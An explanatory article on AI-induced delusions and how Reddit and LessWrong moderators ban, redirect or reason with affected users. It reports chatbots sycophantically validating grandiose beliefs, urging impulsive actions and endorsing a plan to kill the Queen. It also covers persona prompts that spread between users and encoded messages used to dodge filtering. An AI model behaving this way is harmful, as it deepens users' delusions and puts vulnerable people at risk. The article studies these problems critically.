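# How online communities respond to people in AI-related mental health crises

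## What are AI delusions, and why do online communities meet them first?

An AI delusion is a fixed false belief that a person forms or strengthens in conversation with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reports multiplied in spring 2025, and many of the early ones appeared on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums called subreddits. Moderators, mostly unpaid volunteers, run the subreddits under their own rules. People with AI delusions posted there about what they thought they had found, and their partners, relatives and friends posted about them. Moderators and other users were often the first outsiders to respond.

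The pattern became widely visible through a thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which a user of r/ChatGPT, a subreddit about the chatbot, started at the end of April 2025 to describe what was happening to their partner. According to Deccan Herald, the post described ChatGPT addressing the partner as a kind of messiah, a superior human with answers to the universe. Strangers replied with similar stories. VICE's *ChatGPT Is Making Some People Experience Extreme Spiritual Delusions* describes comments about loved ones who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the secrets of the universe, or was a gateway to God, or was God. Miles Klee, a reporter for Rolling Stone, contacted some of the commenters. One woman said the chatbot had given her partner mystical nicknames and a divine mission. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* and the VICE article both relied on Klee's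 article, so this early coverage amounts to one body of testimony, which came mainly from relatives rather than from the people affected.

### A symptom, a syndrome and a disputed name

The DSM-5-TR, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11, adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported cases with both definitions. It cites a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said they think AI systems are already conscious. Because of the cultural condition, that opinion alone cannot make someone delusional. The relatives on Reddit described a narrower conviction, resistant to argument, that a chatbot had singled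 out one particular person.

Psychosis is a wider term than delusion. It means a serious loss of contact with reality, and its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that aren't there) and disorganised thinking. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports. They found clear signs of delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The popular label "AI psychosis" therefore fits these cases badly. "AI delusion" describes the symptom without implying a diagnosis, which requires meeting the person.

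Some clinicians still see a use for the label. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognised name could prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, give researchers shared criteria for counting cases, and put pressure on developers. They also think these cases differ from older delusions about radios and satellites, because a chatbot can help to develop the delusion. However, existing diagnoses may already cover these cases, with heavy chatbot use recorded as a trigger. The label also carries stigma, and people already stretch it to cover mania and emotional dependence. Forums have particular reason to be careful with it, because people may start to interpret their own experience through a term they first met online.

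The label "AI psychosis" also implies that AI causes the psychosis, which is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that found 28 people with psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of them and was the object of the delusion in 21%. It rarely triggered symptoms. This is evidence against reading "AI psychosis" as psychosis caused by AI, at least for people who reach psychiatric care. But the study covered a single site and used a rating system that had not been clinically validated. The records would also not include someone who spent three weeks convinced they had made a mathematical breakthrough and then recovered at home.

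### What people come to believe

Morrin's group sorted its 17 cases into three themes. Some people believed they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, often along with a mission. Some believed the chatbot was sentient or divine, and others had formed a romantic or other attachment to it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports a variation on the romantic theme.

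Scientific breakthroughs are the other recurring subject. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how ChatGPT credited a corporate recruiter in Toronto with a formula that would break the internet and advised the recruiter to warn national security agencies. The themes also overlap. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the transcripts of 19 people and found many pseudoscientific theories mixed with mystical elements, alongside beliefs that the user had made the chatbot sentient.

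Most of the reported beliefs are grandiose. Users believe they are chosen, gifted or the first to discover something. Persecutory beliefs are reported less often, which may be partly because people who fear surveillance are less inclined to go public than people who believe they have had a revelation.

### How a chatbot keeps a false belief going

The process begins in training, when developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those answers are accurate. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

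A chatbot's agreement can seriously mislead even a careful reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who starts at even odds between two hypotheses and updates on each reply exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user does not know that the chatbot sometimes chooses replies to validate the user's current view. Some of these simulated users end up at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. Random false replies at the same rate also mislead some users, but significantly fewer, because they are unrelated to what the user already thinks. Flattering errors push the user further in the direction they were leaning, and their next message then invites more of the same. This is a small-scale version of a delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot build on each other's claims over many messages.

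Evidence from real people is more limited. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) pairs a similar model with an online experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while talking to an AI agent, and reports beliefs "markedly divergent from reality". But guessing a rule in an online task is very different from having a delusion, such as believing oneself a prophet.

In role-play, a chatbot's agreement becomes part of a story. Chatbots take on roles from the user's cues, and some of the conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied seem to have begun as fiction before drifting into sincere belief. The text need not show when the user stops pretending. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, adds that people use a chatbot both as a tool for thinking and as a companion, so it can supply confirmation that people ordinarily get from one another. Osler's main example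 is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika in December 2021 about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured Chail that he was "well trained" and that the plan could work.

Memory lets a chatbot continue a delusional storyline from one chat to the next without the user having to explain it again. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur who has spoken publicly about a roughly six-month obsession with ChatGPT, had told the chatbot about growing up in an abusive religious community. He told Harrison Dupré in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* that ChatGPT then took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from those years.

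Length makes all of this worse. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and Mehta and colleagues have measured part of what happens in them. They recruited their 19 participants through a support group, the Human Line Project, and through media contacts, and obtained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of later ones, with an effect that shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) at each turn, giving a half-life of ln 2/λ turns. They estimated this separately for four directions of influence:

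| Direction of influence | Strength of one message (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly influences the chatbot's replies, but the effect nearly disappears within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on the user starts out weaker but is the larger of the two after about two turns. On average, the strongest influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to stay consistent with what it has written. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven. Sycophancy is therefore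 only part of the mechanism, and perhaps the smaller part.

These figures describe the order of events and do not prove cause. All 19 people had been through fairly severe episodes, and the labels are rough. About a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional were not, by human judgement. Still, a version of the statistical model with no influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users. If the pattern holds, starting a new chat should help to break a spiral, and memory across chats should make this less effective, but the study tested neither point.

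### The GPT-4o updates of spring 2025

OpenAI changed ChatGPT three times in about a month. On 27 March 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) describes this version as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". On 10 April OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out another version of GPT-4o. Users mocked the model's flattery, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw that version.

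OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the late-April version of GPT‑4o was sycophantic and had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal team had warned that the version felt off, and that OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials preferred it and came back more often.

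People dispute how much any of these updates contributed to the delusions. The late-April version is unlikely to be the main cause, because it was live for only a few days and the partner in the Reddit post was already deep in the belief by the time OpenAI withdrew it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post, blames the 27 March update instead, because stories of "awakened" chatbots increased sharply at the start of April. That claim rests on one person's look through the public posts of hundreds of Reddit accounts, without a systematic count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries lend it some support, having found that the rollback restored the late-March version, which was among those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. But they also report that Altman received strange emails in March from users who felt ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe, and an update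 released on the 27th is unlikely to have caused those.

The evidence that chatbot memory contributes to AI delusions comes mostly from people's recollections. One man told Harrison Dupré that he and another husband had realised during a phone call that both their marriages had begun to break down after the April memory update. But people who look back for a turning point often find one, and *The Rise of Parasitic AI* places the surge before the update. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

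None of the three updates was necessary for these crises to occur. Chail's conversations took place in 2021, on a different product. One husband in Klee's reporting began using a chatbot around 2023, according to KQED. Journalists have also linked crises to Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's first release in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing over the same period, so the timing is weak evidence that the model was responsible. Most likely, the spring updates made an existing problem more common, but outsiders cannot estimate by how much without OpenAI's data. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, but Au Yeung and colleagues note that newer models from several companies are still sycophantic.

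### Why forums see cases early

A delusion does not feel like a symptom to the person who has it, so someone who believes they have made a discovery looks for readers before a doctor, and Reddit has readers for almost any subject. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a typical course: someone uses an account, sometimes one long dormant, to post an introduction on behalf of an "awakened" chatbot in several AI-sentience communities, forums whose members largely believe that particular chatbots are conscious. Sometimes the chatbot urges the user to tell others, as happened with the recruiter in Toronto.

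Relatives, by contrast, come because they are watching someone change and want to know whether it has happened to anyone else. In April 2025 the problem had no agreed name and no entry in a diagnostic manual, so other people's stories were the most useful thing they could find by searching.

OpenAI could have seen the conversations, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun to check for psychological distress. Judging by publication dates, clinicians seem to have noticed later. The Vanderbilt team reviewed its records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, and published in October 2026, almost a year and a half after the Reddit thread. Publication always trails practice, so this gap is little evidence of how long any one person went without care. Individuals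 may usually post before they see a clinician, but so far this is only a reasonable guess. Even when they do see one, a doctor who does not ask about chatbots may treat the psychosis without learning of the conversations behind it.

Volunteer moderators can fairly be called "first responders" if the term means only that they arrive first, although a partner or parent may already have been worried for weeks. An ambulance crew has training, a duty to attend and a hospital to drive to. Moderators signed up to keep a forum on topic. They can remove a post, ban an account or write a reply, usually to a stranger whose location and history they don't know.

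Volunteers also cannot diagnose users. In a study by Mehta and colleagues, three human raters reached only moderate agreement on whether a user's message endorsed a delusion (a kappa score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Jokes, fiction and religious statements are especially easy to misread, and a moderator may have only one post to judge from. It is much easier to decide whether that post belongs on the forum, and moderators of general subreddits have tended to do so quickly, by removing it.

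## Why do some communities ban these users, and where do the users go?

Some of the earliest reported bans came from r/accelerate, a subreddit for people who want AI to advance quickly. Latin Times (2025) describes it as an alternative to more sceptical technology forums. By early June 2025, its moderators had announced that they were banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god". The moderators said they had banned "over 100" such users and reported an "uptick" that month, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*.

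That figure is the moderators' count of accounts they judged to be delusional. Some of the accounts may have belonged to people who were joking, role-playing or promoting a project. The count is a rough measure of how much of this material the moderators were dealing with, but very weak evidence of how many people were unwell.

The moderators had been quietly banning people for some time before they told the rest of the forum. Their reason is not known. Announcing each ban would have invited the banned person to argue and other members to join in, and the moderators may have wanted to avoid that. Quiet bans also take less time.

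In the announcement, the moderators called the users "schizoposters", internet slang that turns schizophrenia into an insult, and one wrote that there were far more "crazy people" about than anyone realised. The same moderator also blamed the chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is slang for lavish flattery) that were charming unstable people "in a very unhealthy way". That is a fair lay account of sycophancy, but "schizoposters" describes the users poorly, because the cases that Morrin's group examined looked little like schizophrenia. Latin Times adds that the subreddit also called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published, unreviewed paper about recursive feedback loops in AI. Many of the banned users claimed to have built "recursive AI", so the moderators had taken this label from writing rather similar to the posts they were removing.

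### What a ban protects and what it costs

The most ordinary reason for a ban is the volume of posts. Someone with a chatbot can produce long posts much faster than volunteers can read them. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes users who spread chatbot-written posts across a wide range of subreddits and were hardly deterred by removals. A forum that leaves such posts up soon becomes useless for what its members came to discuss. But banned users can return under new accounts, as Discord acknowledges in *Ban Evasion and Advanced Harassment*, a guide for moderators on its chat service. The guide is about harassment, but any ban has this weakness.

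Moderators also worry that the beliefs will spread to other vulnerable members. Some users post prompts meant to bring out a similar "awakened" character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few and judged that about half of them worked. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often started with such a prompt from elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the beliefs spread, because there were few transcripts and a chatbot can play a mystical character without making its user delusional. Still, r/accelerate had particular reason to be careful. Many of its members already expect superhuman AI, so a claim that it has arrived will sound less absurd to them than to people who don't expect it.

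Volunteer moderators also cannot treat anyone. Even arguing may be futile, because according to Lopez, many of these users were writing nearly all their comments with the chatbot. A moderator who rebuts such a comment may get a reply that the chatbot wrote. If moderators leave the post up without commenting, its author is exposed to whatever other people reply.

But a ban also risks isolating users, because it takes away some of the people who might have disagreed with them and leaves the chatbot to supply the confirmation that Osler describes. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) similarly argue that stigma stops people with AI companions from talking openly about their experiences, which cuts them off from "collective sensemaking" that might help them judge those experiences critically. This is their interpretation of 20 interviews, and they did not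 measure whether isolated users became more dependent. Lopez reports that recovery most often followed "a lie too blatant" from the chatbot, which suggests that contrary evidence can persuade users but does not have to come from a forum.

A ban may also confirm a belief in persecution. Someone who thinks powerful people are suppressing their discovery can easily take an unexplained ban as proof, and may well ask the chatbot what it means. A sycophantic chatbot could agree that it is proof. This prediction is plausible but doesn't rest on documented cases. If it is right, unexplained bans are the riskiest kind, because they leave the person to make up the reason.

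The last objection is that moderators end up diagnosing strangers. Discord tells its moderators that only a trained clinician can diagnose a disorder, but then gives them four characteristics to look for in "high-conflict people", an informal category. This shows how hard it is to run a forum without sorting people by temperament. The moderators of r/accelerate seem to have gone further and given their judgement of the person as the reason for the ban.

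A banned user whose posts drew only insults may be better off without the forum, but the loss could be serious if one patient member was still talking to them. Much of the case for removal concerns the posts, while the case against it mostly concerns how moderators treat the person. A moderator can remove a manifesto because a chatbot wrote it, and tell the user so, without giving any opinion about the user's mental state.

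### Banning a topic instead of a person

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people in romantic relationships with chatbots, took roughly this approach. Its Rule 8 prohibits discussion of whether chatbots are sentient or conscious. The forum's description mentions that members voted for the rule and that it covers posts by members and by their AI alike, as The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025) reports. Anyone who sees a breach should report it to the moderators and not argue.

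The subreddit's moderators explained the rule by saying that "AI sentience/consciousness talk tends to derail what the community is about" (quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI*, a study of the subreddit by Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). No post can settle whether a companion is conscious, and each attempt implies that some members are deluded and others are callous. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions. One described "two camps of people": those who think a companion is only a machine reflecting what its user puts in, and those who suspect there is a little more to it. A reporter for InsideHook found that most users on the subreddit accept that their companions are not conscious, so the rule mainly restricted a minority view.

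Rule 8 is much easier for moderators to apply than a ban on delusional people, because it concerns only what a post is about. Someone whose post is removed can keep their account and still post about other topics. The subreddit handles flooding similarly, by requiring posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written. Members voted for Rule 8, so a removal under it also looks less like one moderator's judgment of one person.

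However, the rule prevents members from discussing their doubts as well as their beliefs. A member who has begun to suspect that a companion is alive cannot ask the others what they think, although they know these conversations better than almost anyone. The rule also doesn't eliminate the subject, since Pataranutaporn and colleagues found members still discussing how authentic their relationships were.

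It is unknown whether Rule 8 protects anyone from delusion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI up to August 2025. The model labeled 4.6% of them as showing signs of "reality dissociation", but a second model agreed with it only moderately on such classifications. The subreddit also already had rules about what members could post, and there is no version without rules to compare it with. The moderators never presented Rule 8 as a mental-health measure, so any protection would be a side effect.

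The rule also makes the question harder to study. Moderators of several companion communities reviewed the questions in a survey that Lee and colleagues had prepared for them. Questions about how human the companions seemed raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious, so the researchers cut them from the versions for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and one other subreddit. They thus lost a chance to learn how many members of those two communities believe AI is conscious.

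People who do hold this belief have had reason to go elsewhere. In *Mine Is Really Alive*, a New York magazine feature, Shapiro (2025) reports that communities devoted to chatbot romance think members cross a line when they call their AI lovers "real". Shapiro also reports that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has split more than once, amid death threats and accusations of mental illness. It is unclear how much Rule 8 contributed to the splits, since the dispute it was meant to end could have caused them on its own.

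### From removal to AI-sentience communities

The main evidence on where people go comes from a survey Lopez published in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose moderators were also rejecting many chatbot-written posts. To learn what people with apparently "awakened" chatbots were doing online, Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. Lopez did this all by hand, using no AI to find or record cases, to avoid depending on the technology under study.

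*The Rise of Parasitic AI* divides Lopez's findings into monthly stages from April to August 2025. In April, users came to believe that their chatbots had awakened. In May they introduced the new characters, or personas, on Reddit. Their earlier interests faded from their posts, and soon the chatbot was writing most of what they published. Around June many took up a project: some wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights, and others circulated prompts or saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue on another model. Founding a subreddit, Discord server or personal website was also very common. By July some accounts carried almost nothing written by a human, and personas held long conversations with each other while their users copied the messages back and forth. In August the activity declined, and people began returning to their old interests. Lopez attributes this mainly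 to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August, although the company restored the model within days.

In the July stage, when users were posting most heavily, general subreddits quickly removed these posts. Lopez writes that removal was "often the impetus" for creating AI-sentience communities. If so, moderators were helping to populate new forums where nobody was likely to object to the posts.

Those communities give some grounds for concern. In many of the exchanges Lopez read, personas declare their self-awareness and affirm each other's. When a user pastes such a reply into a chat, the chatbot receives more text endorsing the belief, which makes another delusional reply much more likely, according to Mehta and colleagues' figures. On a general subreddit, at least some of the replies would have been sceptical. But users also find company and acceptance in these communities, and Lopez thought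 many of the cases were benign, though outcomes across the cases ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

Lopez's chronology complicates the link between removals and the founding of new subreddits. In the May stage, users were already posting their introductions across "a bunch of" AI-sentience subreddits, so a good number existed before posting and removals peaked. Some founders also had a reason unrelated to moderators, which was to spread what Lopez calls Spiralism, a quasi-religious set of ideas that seems to have come largely from the chatbots. Lopez orders the stages by month partly for the sake of the narrative, and notes that the timing varies a great deal, that the stages don't always come in this order, and that the projects were more spread out than the sequence implies.

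A bigger problem is that Lopez found the accounts through their posts about awakened chatbots. Someone who lost interest after a moderator removed their post in May would probably never have appeared in the survey. There was also no comparison group of users whose posts stayed up, and an outsider reading Reddit often cannot tell why a post is gone or whether its author was also banned. The survey is decent evidence that some people founded new communities after removals, but it cannot show what share of users whose posts were removed did so, or whether they would have done the same if moderators had left them alone.

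It is also only partly a survey of people with AI delusions. Lopez described psychosis as "the exception, not the rule", and as probably a separate though related phenomenon. Many users were fairly tentative and added disclaimers about how little they knew of the subject. How such users move between forums may be weak evidence about someone who has stopped sleeping and believes they are a prophet.

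One reader raised a different objection in the comments, arguing that Lopez had described the texts closely but hardly asked what the users believed. The reader compared this to describing Christianity as a kind of writing that spreads by infecting people, without mentioning what Christians believe. If users believe they are helping sentient beings in distress, much of their behaviour is ordinary, if misguided, altruism. Lopez replied that the omission was deliberate, to avoid drawing hostile attention to strangers or psychoanalysing them, and that inflated self-importance was also a large part of the users' motive. The objection is a good one, and such beliefs make displacement more likely, because anyone who sees a removed post as the silencing of a sentient being has a strong reason to build a place where that cannot happen.

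*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, praises the cataloguing but points out that the cases are not independent. Users read one another's posts and reuse one another's prompts, and the chatbots learned from largely overlapping text. The blogger is criticizing Lopez's suggestion that similar language across many personas might be a sign of real experience, but the criticism applies equally to the stages. If a few early users founded subreddits after a removal and wrote about it, later users could have copied them, so a hundred accounts that follow the same course may amount to far fewer than a hundred separate observations.

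A more speculative essay, *Persona Parasitology*, draws on the biology of parasites to predict that if AI companies train against this material, subtler personas and new markers will replace the recognisable ones, perhaps within months. It predicts that filtering on social media will have a similar effect fairly quickly. Lopez had already seen users and chatbots experimenting with encoded messages. The analogy is loose, and the essay doesn't provide the evidence its prediction needs. But it does raise a problem for moderators, who will see fewer of these posts if people learn to disguise them, even if just as many people are in trouble.

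### Ridicule and the retreat to private servers

People also leave public forums without being banned, because of how other users treat them. The best evidence comes from two interview studies of people with AI companions, most of whom were not in crisis.

In data collected between October and December 2025, Lee and colleagues found that the people they interviewed tended to prefer private or invite-only groups to public forums such as Reddit, where they expected harassment and trolling. Those who wanted to discuss "emergent behaviour", meaning signs that a companion was more than a program, had the hardest time. One participant said such people are often told "you're mentally ill, go touch grass". The researchers conclude that users have separated into groups according to what they think AI is doing.

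The same study sorted 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI by topic and scored their words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Discussion of outsiders was somewhat less pleasant than the rest (by 0.27 standard deviations), but more intense (0.41) and more assertive (0.54). Members found outside ridicule unpleasant and responded by defending AI companionship with some energy. This suggests that mockery may not talk people out of a belief, although the analysis covers a whole community and cannot show whether any individual's beliefs became firmer.

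Sometimes the hostility includes threats as well as mockery. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 AI companion users in November 2025. One participant had posted a screenshot of a conversation and deleted it within two hours, after commenters called her psychotic and told her to see a therapist. She has also received death threats, rape threats and threats to publish her personal details. She knew of another woman on the same Discord server who had received harassing letters at home. Another participant disliked it when people assumed they had a pathology and needed "rescue", so even well-meant concern from strangers can evidently feel hostile.

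Some of the people rejected by these communities understood the risks well. One of Eom and colleagues' participants spoke of "AI-guided delusions" and explained that a chatbot knows only what its user tells it, so it can reflect a distorted picture back. This person also chose carefully where to share chatbot-written text. Public forums are losing some of the members best able to recognise a delusional spiral in someone else.

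Moving to a private server takes little effort. The InsideHook reporter, who had set up an AI girlfriend for an article, messaged a few active users from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI to ask where else people like them talked, and was sent a link to a Discord server. Someone who is seriously unwell could presumably do the same, and then relatives searching Reddit wouldn't find their posts and outside moderators wouldn't see them. A private server may well be kinder than the forum they left, but how well its members would handle a crisis depends on who runs it.

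Members of these communities also learn from one another how to steer their companions' behaviour. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people reported doing more of this after they joined communities that share such knowledge. Some of that steering restores the way a companion behaved before a safety measure changed it. Most users do this to keep a relationship they value, but someone with an AI delusion could be undoing a safeguard just as it begins to work. The survey had only 43 respondents and did not ask about delusions.

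No published study appears to have followed people after a forum banned them over an AI delusion. Researchers have tracked users after bans on pro-eating-disorder and conspiracy content, but those bans mostly removed whole communities, whereas the r/accelerate moderators removed individuals one at a time. A rough study seems feasible, because moderators know which accounts they banned and many of those accounts will have kept posting in public. Researchers would still miss anyone who moved to a private server, and they could not distinguish people who had recovered from people who now talked only to the chatbot.

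## Can a forum redirect people as well as turn them away?

Moderators who remove a post can also tell its author why and suggest what to do next. LessWrong, the forum where Lopez published, has done this in public. Its staff review each new user's first post or comment before it appears. In July 2025, a moderator who posts as Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing an "emergent", recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Raemon asked whether someone would write a standard post to talk these users out of it.

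The figure was a rough estimate. Another moderator's table suggested an average nearer to 8 a day in the previous month, up from less than 1 before that. Both figures count posts of a certain kind, and nobody knows how many of the people who wrote them had an AI delusion.

Chatbots may have sent many of these newcomers. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this sort of material, and every one included LessWrong among its suggestions. Some of the chats used free accounts with no history, so those suggestions didn't just reflect the user's own interests. A handful of chats can't show how many newcomers arrived this way. But if many did, LessWrong was getting far more of these posts than other forums of its size, and the people posting them probably knew little about its standards.

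### Rejection with a reason

LessWrong had built its system for rejecting posts two years earlier, during an influx of newcomers interested in AI. Ruby (2023), a moderator, described it in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Moderators choose from a set of standard reasons, send the author a longer explanation of each reason chosen, and often add a personal message. The rejected post then goes on a public list, usually with the reason attached. Anyone who disagrees can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly open thread or write a post about it.

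Ruby defended the list by arguing that moderators had previously faced a bad choice. They could let a weak post through and leave dozens of users to vote it down, or block it out of sight, where nobody would catch their mistakes. The list is nearly the opposite of the quiet bans on r/accelerate, because the author learns what was wrong with the post and other users can check whether the moderators are being fair.

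The standard reasons mostly concern the writing, but by September 2025 one of them was that the author seemed likely to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). That is a judgement about the author's situation, although it puts much of the blame on the chatbot.

A public list can also harm people who are unwell. Soon after it opened, one reader found a post on it by someone who heard voices at night. Such a person may later regret that strangers can still read what they wrote, with a moderator's verdict beside it. But the list also shows people how many others have made almost the same discovery, which may be more persuasive than any argument from a moderator. LessWrong could keep most of this benefit by leaving names off the posts.

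### An explanation for people who think they have awakened a chatbot

Justis Mills, who edits other people's drafts, took up Raemon's request in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Mills, 2025). It starts with a list of signs, such as a chatbot that has chosen its own name or told the user they were the first to understand it. Mills promises not to be "cynical or demeaning" about readers or their AI companions. Mills writes that what happened to these readers is more complicated and interesting than "it's fake", but that "it also isn't real".

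The explanation that follows covers training and sycophancy, and also how users can steer language models without meaning to, because the models are very good at inferring from small cues what kind of text someone wants. Mills quotes a Reddit user who had adopted the working hypothesis that a chatbot was conscious, asked it leading questions, and got leading answers. Within about a week the user was becoming psychotic, and later spent time in a mental health facility. An account like this lets readers reinterpret their own conversations without deciding that the chatbot lied to them or that they are stupid.

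Most of the advice is about writing. Mills tells people to write out their idea without AI help, try to fit it into a few sentences and show it to other people. Telling a chatbot to be "brutally honest" is no substitute, because a critic that attacks everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything. Mills ends by sympathising with people whose posts LessWrong has rejected and encouraging them to stay, read and perhaps try again.

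Several commenters thought Mills was writing for two different audiences. One pointed out that a person convinced their chatbot is alive probably isn't wondering whether AI translation is acceptable. Mills replied that the post was meant for someone only slightly affected, such as a teenager with nobody to talk to about these ideas. The post therefore suits the many tentative users Lopez described better than it suits anyone with a fixed delusion.

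A researcher who studies AI consciousness objected that Mills seemed to assume an answer to an open question. Mills replied that the claim was only that a special conversation with one user almost certainly did not create whatever consciousness a chatbot may have. This distinction lets moderators answer a newcomer without first settling whether machines can be conscious. Another commenter argued that mirroring the user cannot be the whole explanation, since chatbots often choose the same name with unconnected users. This criticism is fair, and a reader looking for a reason to dismiss the post could use it.

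Two other comments give some idea of how the post affects people who need it. One reader, who had believed they were talking to a conscious being and had come close to suicide, thanked Mills for saving their life. The moderators waived their usual standards for newcomers to let the comment through. The second reader went through Mills's list line by line and found that most of it didn't apply, or that they had already taken precautions. They took each warning that didn't fit as further evidence that their own case was real. Another commenter had suggested telling readers that "one or more" of the signs was enough, which might reduce this problem but would not remove it.

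Both people chose to comment, so their accounts show only that the post can help and can fail. One critic asked Mills to publish any data on how well the post worked, but neither Mills nor LessWrong appears to have done so. About eight months later, Raemon reported that the site was receiving far fewer "awakening" posts, but the chatbots had also changed by then, which is at least as likely to explain the drop as the post is.

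Another commenter drafted an alternative that began by congratulating the reader. It conceded that the AI might be partly conscious, explained that LessWrong received 20 to 30 such posts a day, and suggested useful things to do for people who wanted to help with AI. It also recommended Reddit as a better place to work through the experience. The draft takes people's motives seriously, which matters if many of them believe they are helping a being in distress. But sending them to Reddit without naming a subreddit could easily lead them to an AI-sentience community.

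### A reality check for scientific discoveries

Mills said little about people who believe they have made a scientific breakthrough. A user called eggsyntax wrote a companion post for them in September 2025. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* sets out three steps:

1. Ask a leading model that has never seen the idea for a critical assessment, with memory and personalisation turned off and preferably from a new account. The wording should not reveal that the idea is the user's own, because chatbots tend to validate work that users present as theirs. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
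2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction that could prove false, record it publicly, and then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest possible version, attach the evidence and politely ask people for feedback.

Suppose a retired electrician has spent a month with a chatbot developing a "coherence law" that supposedly governs all matter, living or not. The electrician decides not to email any physicists if another company's model gives a mostly critical reply, then sends that model a two-page summary without mentioning who wrote it. The reply points out that one equation adds a mass to a frequency, which makes no more sense than adding kilograms to hours. (In the comments, eggsyntax says real submissions have contained this kind of mistake.) The electrician is tempted to paste the criticism into the original chat. The instructions warn against this because a chatbot that has already fooled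 someone will probably explain the criticism away.

A law of everything is too vague to test, so the electrician has to find something it predicts that ordinary biology doesn't. The electrician chooses to test whether seeds sprout sooner when exposed to a certain tone, and records a prediction that 90 out of 100 seeds will sprout within five days with the tone and about 60 without it. A neighbour who doesn't know which tray is which counts 61 with the tone and 63 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of two, but the law predicted a difference of about thirty. The electrician might now decide that the tone was slightly wrong, but that is a new hypothesis and needs a new prediction. If the seeds had responded, the electrician could have sent the results, in a few plain sentences, to someone who studies germination.

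Nobody has to call the electrician deluded. But the method relies on a willingness to be wrong, which a person with a fixed false belief lacks. It will probably help most people who still have doubts, but it may do little for those in the most trouble. There is separate evidence on how other groups have tried to persuade committed believers.

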